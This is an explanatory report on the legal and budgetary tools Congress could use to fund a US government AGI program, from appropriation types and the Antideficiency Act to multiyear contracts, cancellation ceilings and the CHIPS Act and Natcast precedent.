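# Other transaction agreements and multiyear contracts as ways to fund a US government AGI program

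## What the Commission proposed and how Congress pays for a program

US government agencies can use multiyear contracts and other transaction agreements (OTAs) to pay companies for work that takes years. A multiyear contract covers several years of purchases, although Congress approves most of the money one year at a time. An OTA binds both sides as a contract does, but the ordinary procurement rules do not apply to it, and the agency and the company negotiate its terms case by case.

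The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. The proposal appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the Commission's 2024 annual report. Congress created the bipartisan Commission in 2000 for advice on relations with China. The report, published in November 2024, contained 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the AGI program came first. The recommendations are not binding, and Congress would have to pass laws to carry them out.

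### The recommendation

In a recommendation of fewer than 150 words, the Commission asked Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire an AGI capability. It named two specific actions. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," with "associated funding," for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others," at a pace and scale suited to the goal of American leadership in AGI. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" priority rating to items in the AI ecosystem.

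The DX rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. The system is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress periodically renews. A supplier must fill DO-rated orders before ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders before both. The supplier then puts the same rating on its orders for parts, so its own suppliers must prioritize them too. In 2007 the Pentagon gave the DX rating to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq.

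The DX rating brings no funding, although MeriTalk described it as giving AI programs top funding. The government still has to pay for each rated order with money that Congress has appropriated. The rating also becomes less useful as more orders receive it, because all DX orders have equal priority. If the Pentagon gave the rating to every AI industry order for chips, transformers and servers, orders for a data center would have the same priority as orders for a nuclear missile program.

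The Commission based its case for the AGI program on rivalry with China. It described a 2017 Chinese state plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and cited an Economist Intelligence Unit estimate that state-led investment in Chinese chipmaking had passed $150 billion since 2014. It also cited researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who found that 119 of the almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts they examined from 2020 directly concerned AI.

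But the same chapter put the United States ahead on most measures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world cloud market, compared with about 8 percent for China's three largest providers. Industry estimates from early 2024 put Chinese language models at least one or two years behind American ones, although by June some analysts rated two of them equal to OpenAI's GPT-4 on some metrics.

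All of this concerns AI in general, and the Commission presented no evidence that China had a program to build AGI. Nor did it show that American AI companies lacked the money a federal program would supply. It reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were already building with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Parts of its account of Chinese state funding also give reasons to doubt the proposal. The Georgetown researchers found that most "guidance funds," which Chinese governments use to steer capital to favored industries, fall short of their goals, and the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu complained that the country's many language models wasted computing power.

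A supporter can answer that Congress should not wait for proof. The Commission argued that the country that leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. If AGI is such a technology, a law passed after China had visibly started pursuing it might come too late. This is a reason to have contracting powers ready, but it doesn't help Congress decide how much to spend.

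For anyone drafting a bill from the recommendation, its gaps are a bigger problem than its evidence. The Commission did not specify an amount, a lead agency, reports to Congress, or an end date. It asked for contracting authority without saying whether the contracts should follow the ordinary procurement rules. Its definition of AGI makes an end date harder to write because it contains two different tests. AGI is "as good as or better than" human capabilities, and it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system could meet the first test and fail the second, so a contractor and an auditor could disagree about whether the work was finished.

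The comparison with the Manhattan Project does not fill these gaps. The project cost about $2 billion, and Congress provided most of the money through broad Army accounts while only a few members knew what it was for.

### From authorization to payment

The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only under an appropriation made by law. A program goes through four stages between the initial idea and a payment to a supplier. Suppose the Energy Department wants to rent computing power for AGI research in fiscal year 2028, which runs from October 1, 2027, to September 30, 2028.

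Congress first passes an authorization, a law that sets up the program, puts the department in charge and may state that $100 million is "authorized to be appropriated." The authorization does not give the department any money to spend. The figure is in effect a recommendation from the committees that oversee the department to the separate committees that write spending bills.

Congress provides the money through an appropriation, usually in a different law and often in a different amount. In this example, Congress appropriates $80 million, which gives the department budget authority, the legal power to commit the government to pay. The department can commit up to that amount and, unless the act provides otherwise, only until September 30, 2028. The White House budget office releases the money in portions, often by quarter.

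In March 2028 the department signs a contract with a cloud company for twelve months of computing from April 1, at $5 million a month. Signing it creates an obligation, a binding commitment to pay $60 million, and uses up that much of the budget authority. If the department signs no other contracts by the end of September, it can no longer use the remaining $20 million for new ones.

The Treasury pays as the company delivers, with $30 million for April through September and another $30 million for the following six months. Those later months fall in fiscal 2029, but the money still comes from the 2028 appropriation because the department made the commitment in 2028.

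An official could truthfully call this a $100 million, an $80 million or a $60 million program, and the work done by the end of its first fiscal year would total $30 million. A headline figure for an AI program is of little use unless the reader knows which stage it describes.

### Why officials cannot promise more

Suppose the cloud company offers to build a new data center for the department, but only if the department promises to rent it for five years at $60 million a year. The department's official has $80 million. A firm promise of $300 million would violate the Antideficiency Act, both because it would exceed the available money by $220 million and because it would commit the government to payments in years for which Congress has not appropriated money.

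The act dates from 1870. Agencies in the nineteenth century would spend a year's money in a few months, or sign contracts for far more than they had, and then bring Congress bills it could hardly refuse to pay, so in practice officials were deciding what the country spent. The act ended this by making officials personally responsible for staying within the limit. An official who breaks it faces discipline, up to dismissal, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutions are almost unheard of, but few contracting officers want to be the subject of the report that their agency must send to the president and Congress after every violation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gets a copy.

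The Antideficiency Act also applies to open-ended promises to pay. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange wanted the government to reimburse them for what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The Supreme Court refused to read an implied promise to do so into their contracts, partly because an open-ended promise would have violated the act. An AI company that asked the government to bear the cost of any accident with its systems would face the same obstacle, unless a statute allowed it.

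Agencies usually comply with the act by limiting what they commit to. The Energy Department could sign for one year with options to renew, or for five years with a clause that makes each later year depend on new appropriations. Either way, the company bears the risk that Congress stops paying, and it will probably charge more to cover that risk or decide not to build.

The act makes an exception when a law authorizes officials to commit the government before an appropriation. Congress can write such a law for an AGI program. Its wording would determine how much freedom officials gain and how much of the company's risk it removes.

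### Permission to sign and money to pay

The Commission asked for contracting authority and "associated funding" in a single sentence. Congress normally handles the two in separate bills written by different committees, and it can pass one without the other.

If Congress gave only permission and not the money, the Energy Department could sign its five-year agreement for the data center, but the company would rely on a series of future votes for funding. Agencies can already sign some multiyear contracts on roughly these terms, and the government must pay the company a fee if it cancels.

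Money alone would not be enough either. Even if Congress provided the full $300 million for fiscal 2028, the department could spend an ordinary one-year appropriation only on that year's needs, with an exception for contracts like the twelve-month one in the example. It could not use the money to buy computing for 2032 unless Congress made the funds available for longer or created a special rule for the contract.

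A drafter therefore needs a contracting provision that specifies which agency may sign, for how many years, and what the government owes if it cancels. The drafter also needs a funding provision that sets the amount and the dates on which the money becomes available and lapses.

The word "broad" in the recommendation is hard to turn into law because it could mean longer contracts, more kinds of company, larger sums or fewer rules on competition, and each of these requires a different amendment. Longer contracts also constrain later Congresses, which must either fund each year that an agency has promised in advance or pay to end the contract.

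### What had come of the proposal by December 2026

Since the Commission reported, the government has created a planning committee in the Pentagon, a research program in the Energy Department and new official terms for AI. None of these gives an agency new authority to sign contracts.

Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, tells the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its job is to forecast where AI is heading, study what adversaries are doing and draft policy for advanced systems, including any that approach AGI. Lawfare,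 a publication on national security law, pointed out that the act doesn't define AGI. The committee's report could supply some of the detail that the Commission left out, but the committee has no power to buy anything.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order mostly changes terminology, as Edwards (2026) explains in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*, although its title suggests something close to an AGI program. Agencies must write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence," but they need not revise contracts and grants they have already issued. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

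Until Congress or a president acts on that, the new term covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quoted the definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. A spending bill that used the term without defining it could therefore fund a weather model as well as AGI.

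On the same day, the White House published an accord in which the leaders of six technology companies promised safety controls for their most advanced models. The companies agreed to monitor the models, check the controls with a dedicated internal team, bring in an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. None of the terms Edwards listed for the order or the accord offers the companies a contract or federal money. An executive order could not have created the authority the Commission wanted, because a president can direct how agencies use their existing powers but needs Congress to grant new ones.

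The same limit applies to the Genesis Mission, the closest thing to a funded national AI program. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Federal Register's *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the energy secretary to run a shared computing platform for science, as far as existing law allows. Officials have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up research with AI, and building AGI is not among its stated goals.

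In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the agencies had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. If the whole sum went to those projects, the average would be about $18 million, the size of a research award and far below the price of a large data center. The word "committed" also leaves unclear how much of the $5 billion Congress had appropriated, or how much the agencies had obligated.

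By November the mission's director, Darío Gil, was asking for more money. "We are limited by funding," he told Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Companies and other industry partners had pledged $2.5 billion, but in computing time, access to models and similar help rather than money. The White House had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers had rejected the request. A draft from Senate appropriators capped Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. That cap covers a different group of accounts from the $1.2 billion request, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

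Congress had not yet passed either version. The Energy Department was running on a stopgap law that kept its funding at fiscal 2026 levels and expired on December 11. Such laws usually bar agencies from starting new projects. The interview in which Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" appeared on November 23, 18 days before funding for the department's share of it was due to run out.

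## Choosing how the money is appropriated

Congress appropriates most of the Energy Department's money one year at a time, so a late spending bill can hold up the Genesis Mission. Other kinds of appropriation can make a program's funding steadier. Congress can give an agency several years to commit the money, or set no deadline. It can appropriate money now that becomes available in a later year. It can also provide the money in a law other than the annual appropriations acts.

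### One year, several years or no deadline

An ordinary appropriation expires at the end of its fiscal year, on September 30. The agency then has five years to pay bills from contracts it signed by that date, and after that the Treasury cancels any money left.

A multiyear appropriation works the same way with a later deadline. If Congress voted money for fiscal 2028 through 2032, the department could sign contracts at any time in those five years. A no-year appropriation, which Congress creates with the phrase "to remain available until expended," has no deadline. This matters most when a contract falls through, because an agency can use recovered no-year money for a new contract but can't use money recovered from a lapsed appropriation for new work.

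Pentagon officials usually have one year to commit operations money, two years for research money and three years for procurement money, or five for ships. An AGI program there might train experimental models with research money and buy servers with procurement money, so its funds would lapse on different dates. Congress can change these time limits. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would give officials two years to commit about $2 billion for repairing and modernizing military facilities, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

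When Congress has not passed the regular appropriations acts by October 1, it usually funds programs through a stopgap law called a continuing resolution (Congressional Research Service, *Continuing Resolutions*, 2025). Until the regular acts pass, a program that depends on one-year money usually can't grow, and a new program usually can't start. Agencies can still spend balances from earlier multiyear or no-year appropriations, because Congress has already approved that money.

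The delay can last all year. The military operated under a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025, for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. An AI program that had planned to double its computing that year would have needed Congress to write an exception into the resolution.

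Congress can pass a law rescinding money that the agency has not yet obligated. If the agency has already signed a contract, Congress can still make the agency stop the work, but the government then owes the company whatever the contract provides for. Money that stays available for years is therefore safe from rescission only if the agency obligates it quickly.

A short deadline also creates a risk that the president will withhold the money until it expires. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. In August 2025, President Trump did this with $4.9 billion in foreign aid about a month before the money was due to expire. GAO considers the tactic illegal because the money can expire without a vote in Congress. The Supreme Court nonetheless let him keep withholding $4 billion of that aid while a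 lawsuit continued. The tactic doesn't work on no-year money, which has no deadline.

### Voting money for later years

An advance appropriation is money that Congress approves in one year's act but that becomes available in a later fiscal year. Congress first used advance appropriations in 1962, for grants to build airports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding*. It now uses them for veterans' health care, among other programs. In the act for fiscal 2019, Congress approved $6.1 billion for veterans' medical facilities, available from October 1, 2019, the first day of fiscal 2020. Most of the money was available for one year, and $250 million was available for two. An advance appropriation can also have no deadline, since the term refers only to when the money first becomes available.

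Congress usually votes advance appropriations one year ahead, and occasionally two. When the later year arrives, the program already has its funding and doesn't need a continuing resolution. Supporters say this helps agencies plan and lets them spread a large capital project over several years. Opponents reply that agencies can't always forecast their needs so far ahead, and some members of Congress prefer to keep the control that an annual vote gives them. The forecasting objection is serious for AI because the price and speed of chips can change a great deal in two years.

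Advance appropriations also appeal to appropriators because they count against the spending limits of the year in which the money becomes available. Appropriators can therefore promise future money without giving up anything else in the current bill. Congress caps total advance appropriations through budget resolutions and House rules, so an AGI bill that used them would have to fit under the cap or get a waiver.

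Congress can easily take back advance appropriations. An agency cannot obligate the money before its start date, so until then Congress can rescind all of it without breaking a contract. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act for fiscal 2012 cut $650 million from the $4 billion in rental assistance that Congress had approved a year earlier, while also adding $14.9 billion of new money. Congress had long appropriated money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to protect it from politics. In July 2025, Congress rescinded all of the Corporation's funding for fiscal 2026 and 2027, $535 million for each year, before either sum had become available.

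### Money outside the annual acts

For an AGI program, mandatory money means money that Congress provides outside the annual appropriations acts. Congress usually does this through a budget reconciliation law, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Congress can approve this money at any time of year. The reconciliation law of July 2025 provided about $150 billion for defense, which the Pentagon has until September 30, 2029, to obligate. The same law gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models for science and engineering, to be obligated by September 30, 2026.

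An agency can keep using mandatory money it already has during a continuing resolution. When that money runs out, the resolution does not replace it, because continuing resolutions extend only the annual appropriations acts. Congress can also rescind whatever the agency has not obligated, and the next majority may want to. In the 2025 law, Republicans rescinded unobligated climate funds that Democrats had provided through reconciliation in 2022.

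Reconciliation has another drawback for a program that needs new powers as well as money. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision with no effect, or only an incidental effect, on the budget, and keeping it takes 60 votes. The contracting authority that the Commission wanted and a duty to report to Congress would both be open to that challenge. A party could pass the $10 billion on its own and still need the other party's votes for the rules on spending it.

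### The same $10 billion in five forms

Suppose Congress wants the Energy Department to have $10 billion for computing over fiscal years 2028 to 2032, at $2 billion a year.

| Form | When Congress votes | When the department can obligate the money | When it lapses | Effect of a continuing resolution | How Congress could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | Five times, $2 billion each | During each fiscal year | Each September 30 | Blocks the start in 2028; later holds spending near the previous year's level | Decline to vote the next $2 billion, or rescind what is unobligated |
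| Multiyear | Once, in the 2028 act | October 2027 to September 2032 | September 30, 2032 | Delays the start if the 2028 act is late; none afterward | Rescind what is unobligated |
| No-year | Once, in the 2028 act | From October 2027, with no end date | Never | Delays the start if the 2028 act is late; none afterward | Rescind what is unobligated |
| Advance | Once, in the 2028 act, with $2 billion for that year and $2 billion for each of the next four | $2 billion more each October 1 | Each $2 billion after one year, unless Congress allows longer | Delays only the first $2 billion | Rescind any later year in full before it begins |
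| Mandatory | Once, in a reconciliation law passed in July 2027 | July 2027 to September 2032 | September 30, 2032 | None, but no renewal when the money is gone | Rescind what is unobligated |

A cloud company deciding whether to build a data center would value the multiyear, no-year and mandatory versions most, because each would let the department sign a five-year contract and obligate the full $10 billion in the first year. The advance version would let the department obligate only $2 billion in the first year, even if the announced total were the same. It would also be unusual for Congress to appropriate money four years ahead.

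Money obligated up front is more secure for the company because later Congresses have less control over it. If the department obligated everything in 2028 and Congress changed its mind in 2029, Congress would have no unobligated money left to rescind. The department might also end up paying 2028 prices in 2032 for chips no longer worth using.

Appropriators have their own reason to dislike the multiyear and no-year versions, which count as $10 billion against the limits for fiscal 2028 alone. That is more than eight times the $1.2 billion that both chambers refused to provide for the department's AI and quantum office. The one-year and advance versions would count as $2 billion a year. The mandatory version would not compete with other programs for money in the annual bill, which largely explains why presidents like it.

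### The dispute over one-time defense money

In both 2025 and 2026 the White House requested part of the defense budget in the annual appropriations act and part as one-time mandatory spending. The mandatory part for fiscal 2027 included $43.4 billion to start multiyear contracts for critical munitions. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which the president's party controls, called this "at best, a contradiction in terms." A manufacturer expands a factory because it expects orders to continue, and it can't infer from a single payment what Congress will do in later years.

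The committee also complained that continuing resolutions do not extend programs that Congress funds through reconciliation, so a munitions program could run out of money while Congress argued over the regular appropriations bill. It added that almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had obligated only 50 percent of the law's defense money, a slower pace than the committee usually saw with annual appropriations.

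The 50 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Pentagon still had more than three years to commit the rest. Part of the 2025 money also went to new efforts, such as the Golden Dome missile defense system, while annual appropriations mostly pay for programs that already have contracts. The figure still undercuts any claim that a large one-time sum makes an agency move faster. The agency has to write requirements, choose companies and negotiate prices before it can spend the money.

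Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had made the administration's case in a May 2025 letter to Congress about the fiscal 2026 budget. He argued that reconciliation needs only simple majorities, so Democrats could not demand more domestic spending in return for a larger defense budget. He and the committee can both be right, because he was addressing how to get the money through Congress and the committee was addressing what happens to a program afterward. Appropriators also have their own interest in the dispute, since they write the annual acts.

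The committee responded by moving nearly $69 billion of the requested mandatory money into its annual bill. That included $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts covering nine munitions, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. A sponsor of an AGI program would face the same choice on a smaller scale. One-time money suits things the government buys once, such as a building and its power connection. It is a poor fit for electricity, staff and replacement chips, which the program would have to pay for every year.

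### Paying the full cost or a slice of it

The Senate Appropriations Committee cut ship funding in its fiscal 2027 bill to make room for the munitions. The bill covers only part of the cost of six ships and one aircraft carrier overhaul, and leaves the rest to later years. The committee described this as a more effective use of fiscal 2027 funds.

The Pentagon normally buys equipment under full funding, in which Congress appropriates the entire cost of a usable item before the Pentagon orders it. Under incremental funding, Congress appropriates the cost in yearly installments. Most weapons programs are fully funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025), while aircraft carriers and a few other expensive ships are funded incrementally.

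A $10 billion government data center might take five years to build. With full funding, Congress would have to find the $10 billion in the first year, and members would see the whole price when they voted. With incremental funding, Congress might appropriate $2 billion a year, which would make the project easier to start. Later Congresses would vote on the project every year, but once three-fifths of it had been paid for, they could do little except finish the building or waste the $6 billion.

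The Pentagon normally budgets for research one year at a time and for equipment at full cost up front. An agency that wanted to avoid requesting $10 billion at once would therefore have a reason to call its data center a research project. A drafter can settle how the project is funded by stating in the bill which account the money comes from and whether the agency may start before it has the full amount.

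Incremental funding also differs from an advance appropriation, although both spread the cost over several years. With an advance appropriation, Congress has already appropriated the money for later years and must pass a new law to cancel it, whereas under incremental funding it has not yet appropriated that money.

Advance procurement is money for parts that take a long time to make, which an agency orders before Congress pays for the finished item. Suppose Congress plans to fund the data center in fiscal 2030, but its transformers take two years to arrive. Congress could provide $500 million of advance procurement money in fiscal 2028, and the department could order the transformers that year. If the fiscal 2028 act instead provided the $500 million as an advance appropriation for fiscal 2030, the department could not use it to order anything until October 2029. The Congressional Research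 Service notes that agencies can combine advance procurement with full funding, incremental funding or advance appropriations. The risk is that the government buys the transformers and Congress never funds the data center.

### The CHIPS Act and Natcast

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the closest technology precedent for funding an AGI program. In that single law, Congress appropriated $50 billion to the Commerce Department for semiconductors, with $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. All of it was no-year money, which has no deadline for use, and part of it came as advance appropriations, which become available in later years. The department received $24 billion at once and the rest in four yearly installments of $6 billion to $7 billion.

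By July 2026 the department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). It had paid out $13.1 billion by April. Most companies are paid as they reach milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. Intel, which received $7.865 billion of the payments, is the exception. In August 2025 the department dropped Intel's remaining milestones and treated its six projects as complete, reasoning that the company had already spent enough on eligible costs. In return the government received 9.9 percent of Intel's shares, worth $8.9 billion at the time. Congress had already appropriated the money, so the department could change the deal without a new appropriation.

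The research program made less progress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs it, used OTAs for awards in a competition for sustainable semiconductor materials. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) specified OTAs for a much broader round of research awards lasting up to five years. But most of the research money was meant for one organization. The law required the department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would share expensive equipment, and the Biden administration chose a new nonprofit, Natcast, to operate it.

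In January 2025 NIST awarded Natcast up to $6.3 billion to run the center (NIST, *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast*). A further $1.1 billion for an advanced packaging facility brought the total to $7.4 billion. The main agreement was signed on January 16, four days before President Trump took office, and was to last ten years. A former member of the Commerce Department's industrial advisory committee told Zhang (2025) that one purpose of an independent operator was to keep the center's research away from "the vagaries of annual government funding" (*Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*).

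The agreement with Natcast lasted less than a year. On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the agreement had never had legal force and that the department would not honor it. Lutnick (2025) objected to the terms that made the agreement dependable. The department had to pay Natcast in advance every year, and again whenever Natcast met certain milestones. The department could also end the agreement only for certain reasons and under certain procedures, whereas government contracts normally let an agency end the work whenever it chooses. He described this as an attempt to tie the hands of future administrations.

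His legal argument concerned how Natcast was created. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may create a corporation to do its work only if a law specifically authorizes it. In *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Commerce Department had in effect created Natcast itself. Private trustees signed the papers, but they followed a department guidebook that included a draft charter and bylaws ready to file. Congress had told the department to establish a center and operate it as a public-private consortium, but had never mentioned a new corporation.

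The department's power to make OTAs did not authorize it to create a corporation. The CHIPS Act lets the secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate, and the Biden administration had cited that provision when it announced its plan. But the Office of Legal Counsel called such a general power the "antithesis of a specific authorization." If Congress wanted a new corporation to run an AGI program, it would therefore need to authorize one explicitly, even if it also gave the agency broad freedom over contracts.

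There are reasons to be cautious about the opinion, which came from the administration that wanted the money back and is not a court ruling. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that it had informally suggested to the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, as Zhang reported, but said its earlier reasoning was flawed. The people involved also disagreed about whether Natcast was really beyond the department's control. One former board member complained to Zhang that the department could veto any of Natcast's programs.

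Natcast laid off its employees and ceased operations in September 2025, before anyone had tested the argument in court. The department recovered most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to leases and other shutdown costs. GAO estimated that the change of approach also meant the loss of at least two years of planning. An $825 million project in Albany, New York, to give researchers access to advanced chipmaking equipment was among the projects lost.

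Congress did not take back the $7.4 billion, and the money had no deadline, so the Commerce Department could offer it to others under the broad announcement of September 2025 without a new vote. NIST staff promised a "venture capital-style approach" and encouraged applicants to propose a financial return for taxpayers. By July 2026 the department had made three new awards from the research money, worth $900 million in total, and each company had agreed to give the government equity. The largest was $500 million for SandboxAQ to develop semiconductor materials with AI.

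The 2022 appropriation protected the research program from later Congresses, because the program needed no further vote, but did little to protect it from a later administration. The legal duty to establish the center remained, and in April 2026 the department announced that it would run the center itself, with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation as members. A month later, its officials told GAO they had not yet spoken to any of those three agencies.

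## Signing contracts that run for several years

The kind of appropriation Congress chooses does not decide how long a contract lasts. An agency with funds available for five years can still sign a new contract every year, and the Pentagon can use multiyear procurement, in which a single contract covers two to five years of purchases but Congress appropriates the money each year. Multiyear procurement is the closest thing in existing law to the "broad multiyear contracting authority" the Commission wanted.

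The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a Pentagon program to buy 20 aircraft, four a year for five years. With annual contracts, officials sign for four aircraft each year after Congress funds them. With multiyear procurement, they sign for all 20 in the first year, when Congress has funded only four, and request the rest of the money in the next four budgets.

A contract with options also covers several years of purchases, but the government decides each year whether to buy and owes nothing if it declines. The company can't count on the later orders, so the Congressional Research Service regards such a contract as a series of annual contracts that cannot produce the same savings as a multiyear contract.

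Multiyear contracts can save money in two main ways. A company that expects five years of orders can train workers and buy machinery that it could not justify for one year. The government can also buy parts in bulk, for instance by ordering all 20 aircraft engines needed for a contract in the first year or two. For a data center, bulk buying would work well for transformers and cooling equipment, which change slowly, but poorly for AI chips, which go out of date quickly.

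### From the request to the signature

Section 3501 of title 10, in the U.S. Code's *Multiyear contracts*, sets the rules for military purchases of property. For a contract worth more than $500 million, the secretary of defense starts by asking Congress for specific permission. The request must include preliminary findings on six points:

- The contract will save money compared with annual contracts, or will give the defense industry a stability that annual contracts cannot.
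- The military's minimum need for the item will stay about the same.
- The agency head can be expected to request enough money each year to avoid cancellation.
- The design is stable and the technical risks are not excessive.
- The estimates of cost and savings are realistic.
- The contract will promote national security.

Congress then has to approve the contract in both an appropriations act and a separate law, usually the annual defense authorization act. The contract can't go ahead if either bill leaves it out.

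At least 30 days before signing, the secretary or the under secretary for acquisition must certify that the contract meets the six findings, with a cost analysis to support this. The official must also certify that the contract has a fixed price and that the Pentagon's long-term spending plan includes the money for it. The certification must also state that the program has not had severe cost growth in the past five years, and that suppliers have already delivered enough finished items, at about the expected cost, to show that the estimates are sound.

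Officials can then sign for up to five years of purchases. Each year the Pentagon asks Congress for the next installment, and if Congress refuses, officials have to renegotiate, suspend or end the contract.

### What it costs to stop

If the government ends a multiyear contract early, it usually has to pay the company for investments made in expectation of later orders. The most it would owe is called the cancellation ceiling. The contracting officer sets a ceiling for each year of the contract except the first, under *17.106 Procedures* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's ordinary procurement rules. The ceiling normally falls each year as the company recovers its investment through the price.

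Suppose Congress lets the Pentagon sign a contract for $2 billion of computing a year from fiscal 2028 through 2032. Before delivering anything, the company spends $2.5 billion on a building, power lines and cooling. It recovers that money by including $500 million in each year's price, and the cancellation ceiling covers whatever it has not yet recovered.

| If Congress stops the contract before | The government has paid for computing | It owes a fee of up to | Total cost |
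|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2029 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Fiscal 2031 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| Fiscal 2032 | $8 billion | $500 million | $8.5 billion |

Stopping after two years would therefore bring the price of those two years from $4 billion to $5.5 billion, or $2.75 billion a year.

The Pentagon can fund the cancellation ceiling or leave it unfunded. To fund it, officials would set aside $2 billion in 2028 for a possible cancellation, on top of the $2 billion for that year's computing. If they left it unfunded, the cancellation fee would have to come from money left in the contract, from other unobligated money for the same kind of purchase, or from a new appropriation. Members of Congress who voted to save $2 billion in 2030 might then still have to find $1.5 billion for the fee.

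The law allows unfunded ceilings but makes the Pentagon disclose them. Officials must notify the defense committees 30 days before signing a contract with an unfunded liability above $20 million. If the ceiling exceeds $100 million and the budget does not cover it, they must also list the ceiling for each year and assess the financial risk.

With annual contracts, the government could have stopped after two years without paying a fee. The value of the multiyear contract depends on how much it saves and how likely the government is to stop it early. If it costs 5 percent less than annual contracts, the government saves about $526 million over five years. If Congress stops it after two years, the government has saved about $211 million but owes a $1.5 billion fee, a net loss of about $1.3 billion. On these figures, the contract is worth signing only if the chance of stopping after two years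 is below about 29 percent.

A company that also bought the chips in advance might have $5 billion to recover instead of $2.5 billion, and the fee for cancelling after two years would double to $3 billion. The table shows the saving needed to break even in each case. It assumes that the contract either runs for the full five years or stops after two and that the company claims the whole fee, and it ignores interest.

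| Chance of stopping after two years | Saving needed with a $1.5 billion fee | Saving needed with a $3 billion fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.6 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 25 percent | 4.2 percent | 8.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 9.7 percent | 17.6 percent |

Falling prices are a separate risk. At the start of fiscal 2030 the Pentagon would still have $6 billion of computing to buy under the contract. If the market price of that computing had fallen by 25 percent, the Pentagon could buy it elsewhere for $4.5 billion, but the $1.5 billion fee for leaving the contract would bring the total back to $6 billion. Leaving would save money only if the price had fallen by more than 25 percent.

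A cancellation fee does not always keep the government in a contract. The Navy's contracts for destroyers called for two ships in fiscal 2022, but its budget requested only one, plus $33 million for the cancellation liability. Navy officials told GAO that the main reason was affordability. Congress funded more ships than the Navy had requested. GAO found that Pentagon rules did not require the Navy to explain such a decision to the defense committees. Under Title 10, §239c of the U.S. Code, budget documents from fiscal 2023 onward must describe planned cuts to the quantities in multiyear contracts and how those cuts would affect the defense industry.

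### How much these contracts have saved

Most estimates of the savings from multiyear contracts fall between 5 and 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service, though they range from less than 5 percent to more than 15. These are forecasts the Pentagon made when asking for permission to sign. For the CH-53K helicopter, for example, the Navy expected to save 3.75 percent on airframes and 10 percent on engines.

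In 2012 the Pentagon's own cost assessment office put the savings on four aircraft programs lower, at 2 to 8 percent. These figures are also estimates. According to a Congressional Research Service footnote, the office compared its estimate of what annual contracts would have cost with the price the contractor proposed for a multiyear one. The Pentagon never signed the annual contracts, so no one could observe their actual price.

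Congress approved multiyear contracts for about 140 programs in the 25 years before GAO reviewed them in 2008, counting some programs more than once. GAO found that the Pentagon kept no comprehensive central records of the results and made little effort to check whether the expected savings had appeared. Costs also rose during many of the contracts for reasons unrelated to their length, which made it hard to tell how the multiyear terms had affected costs.

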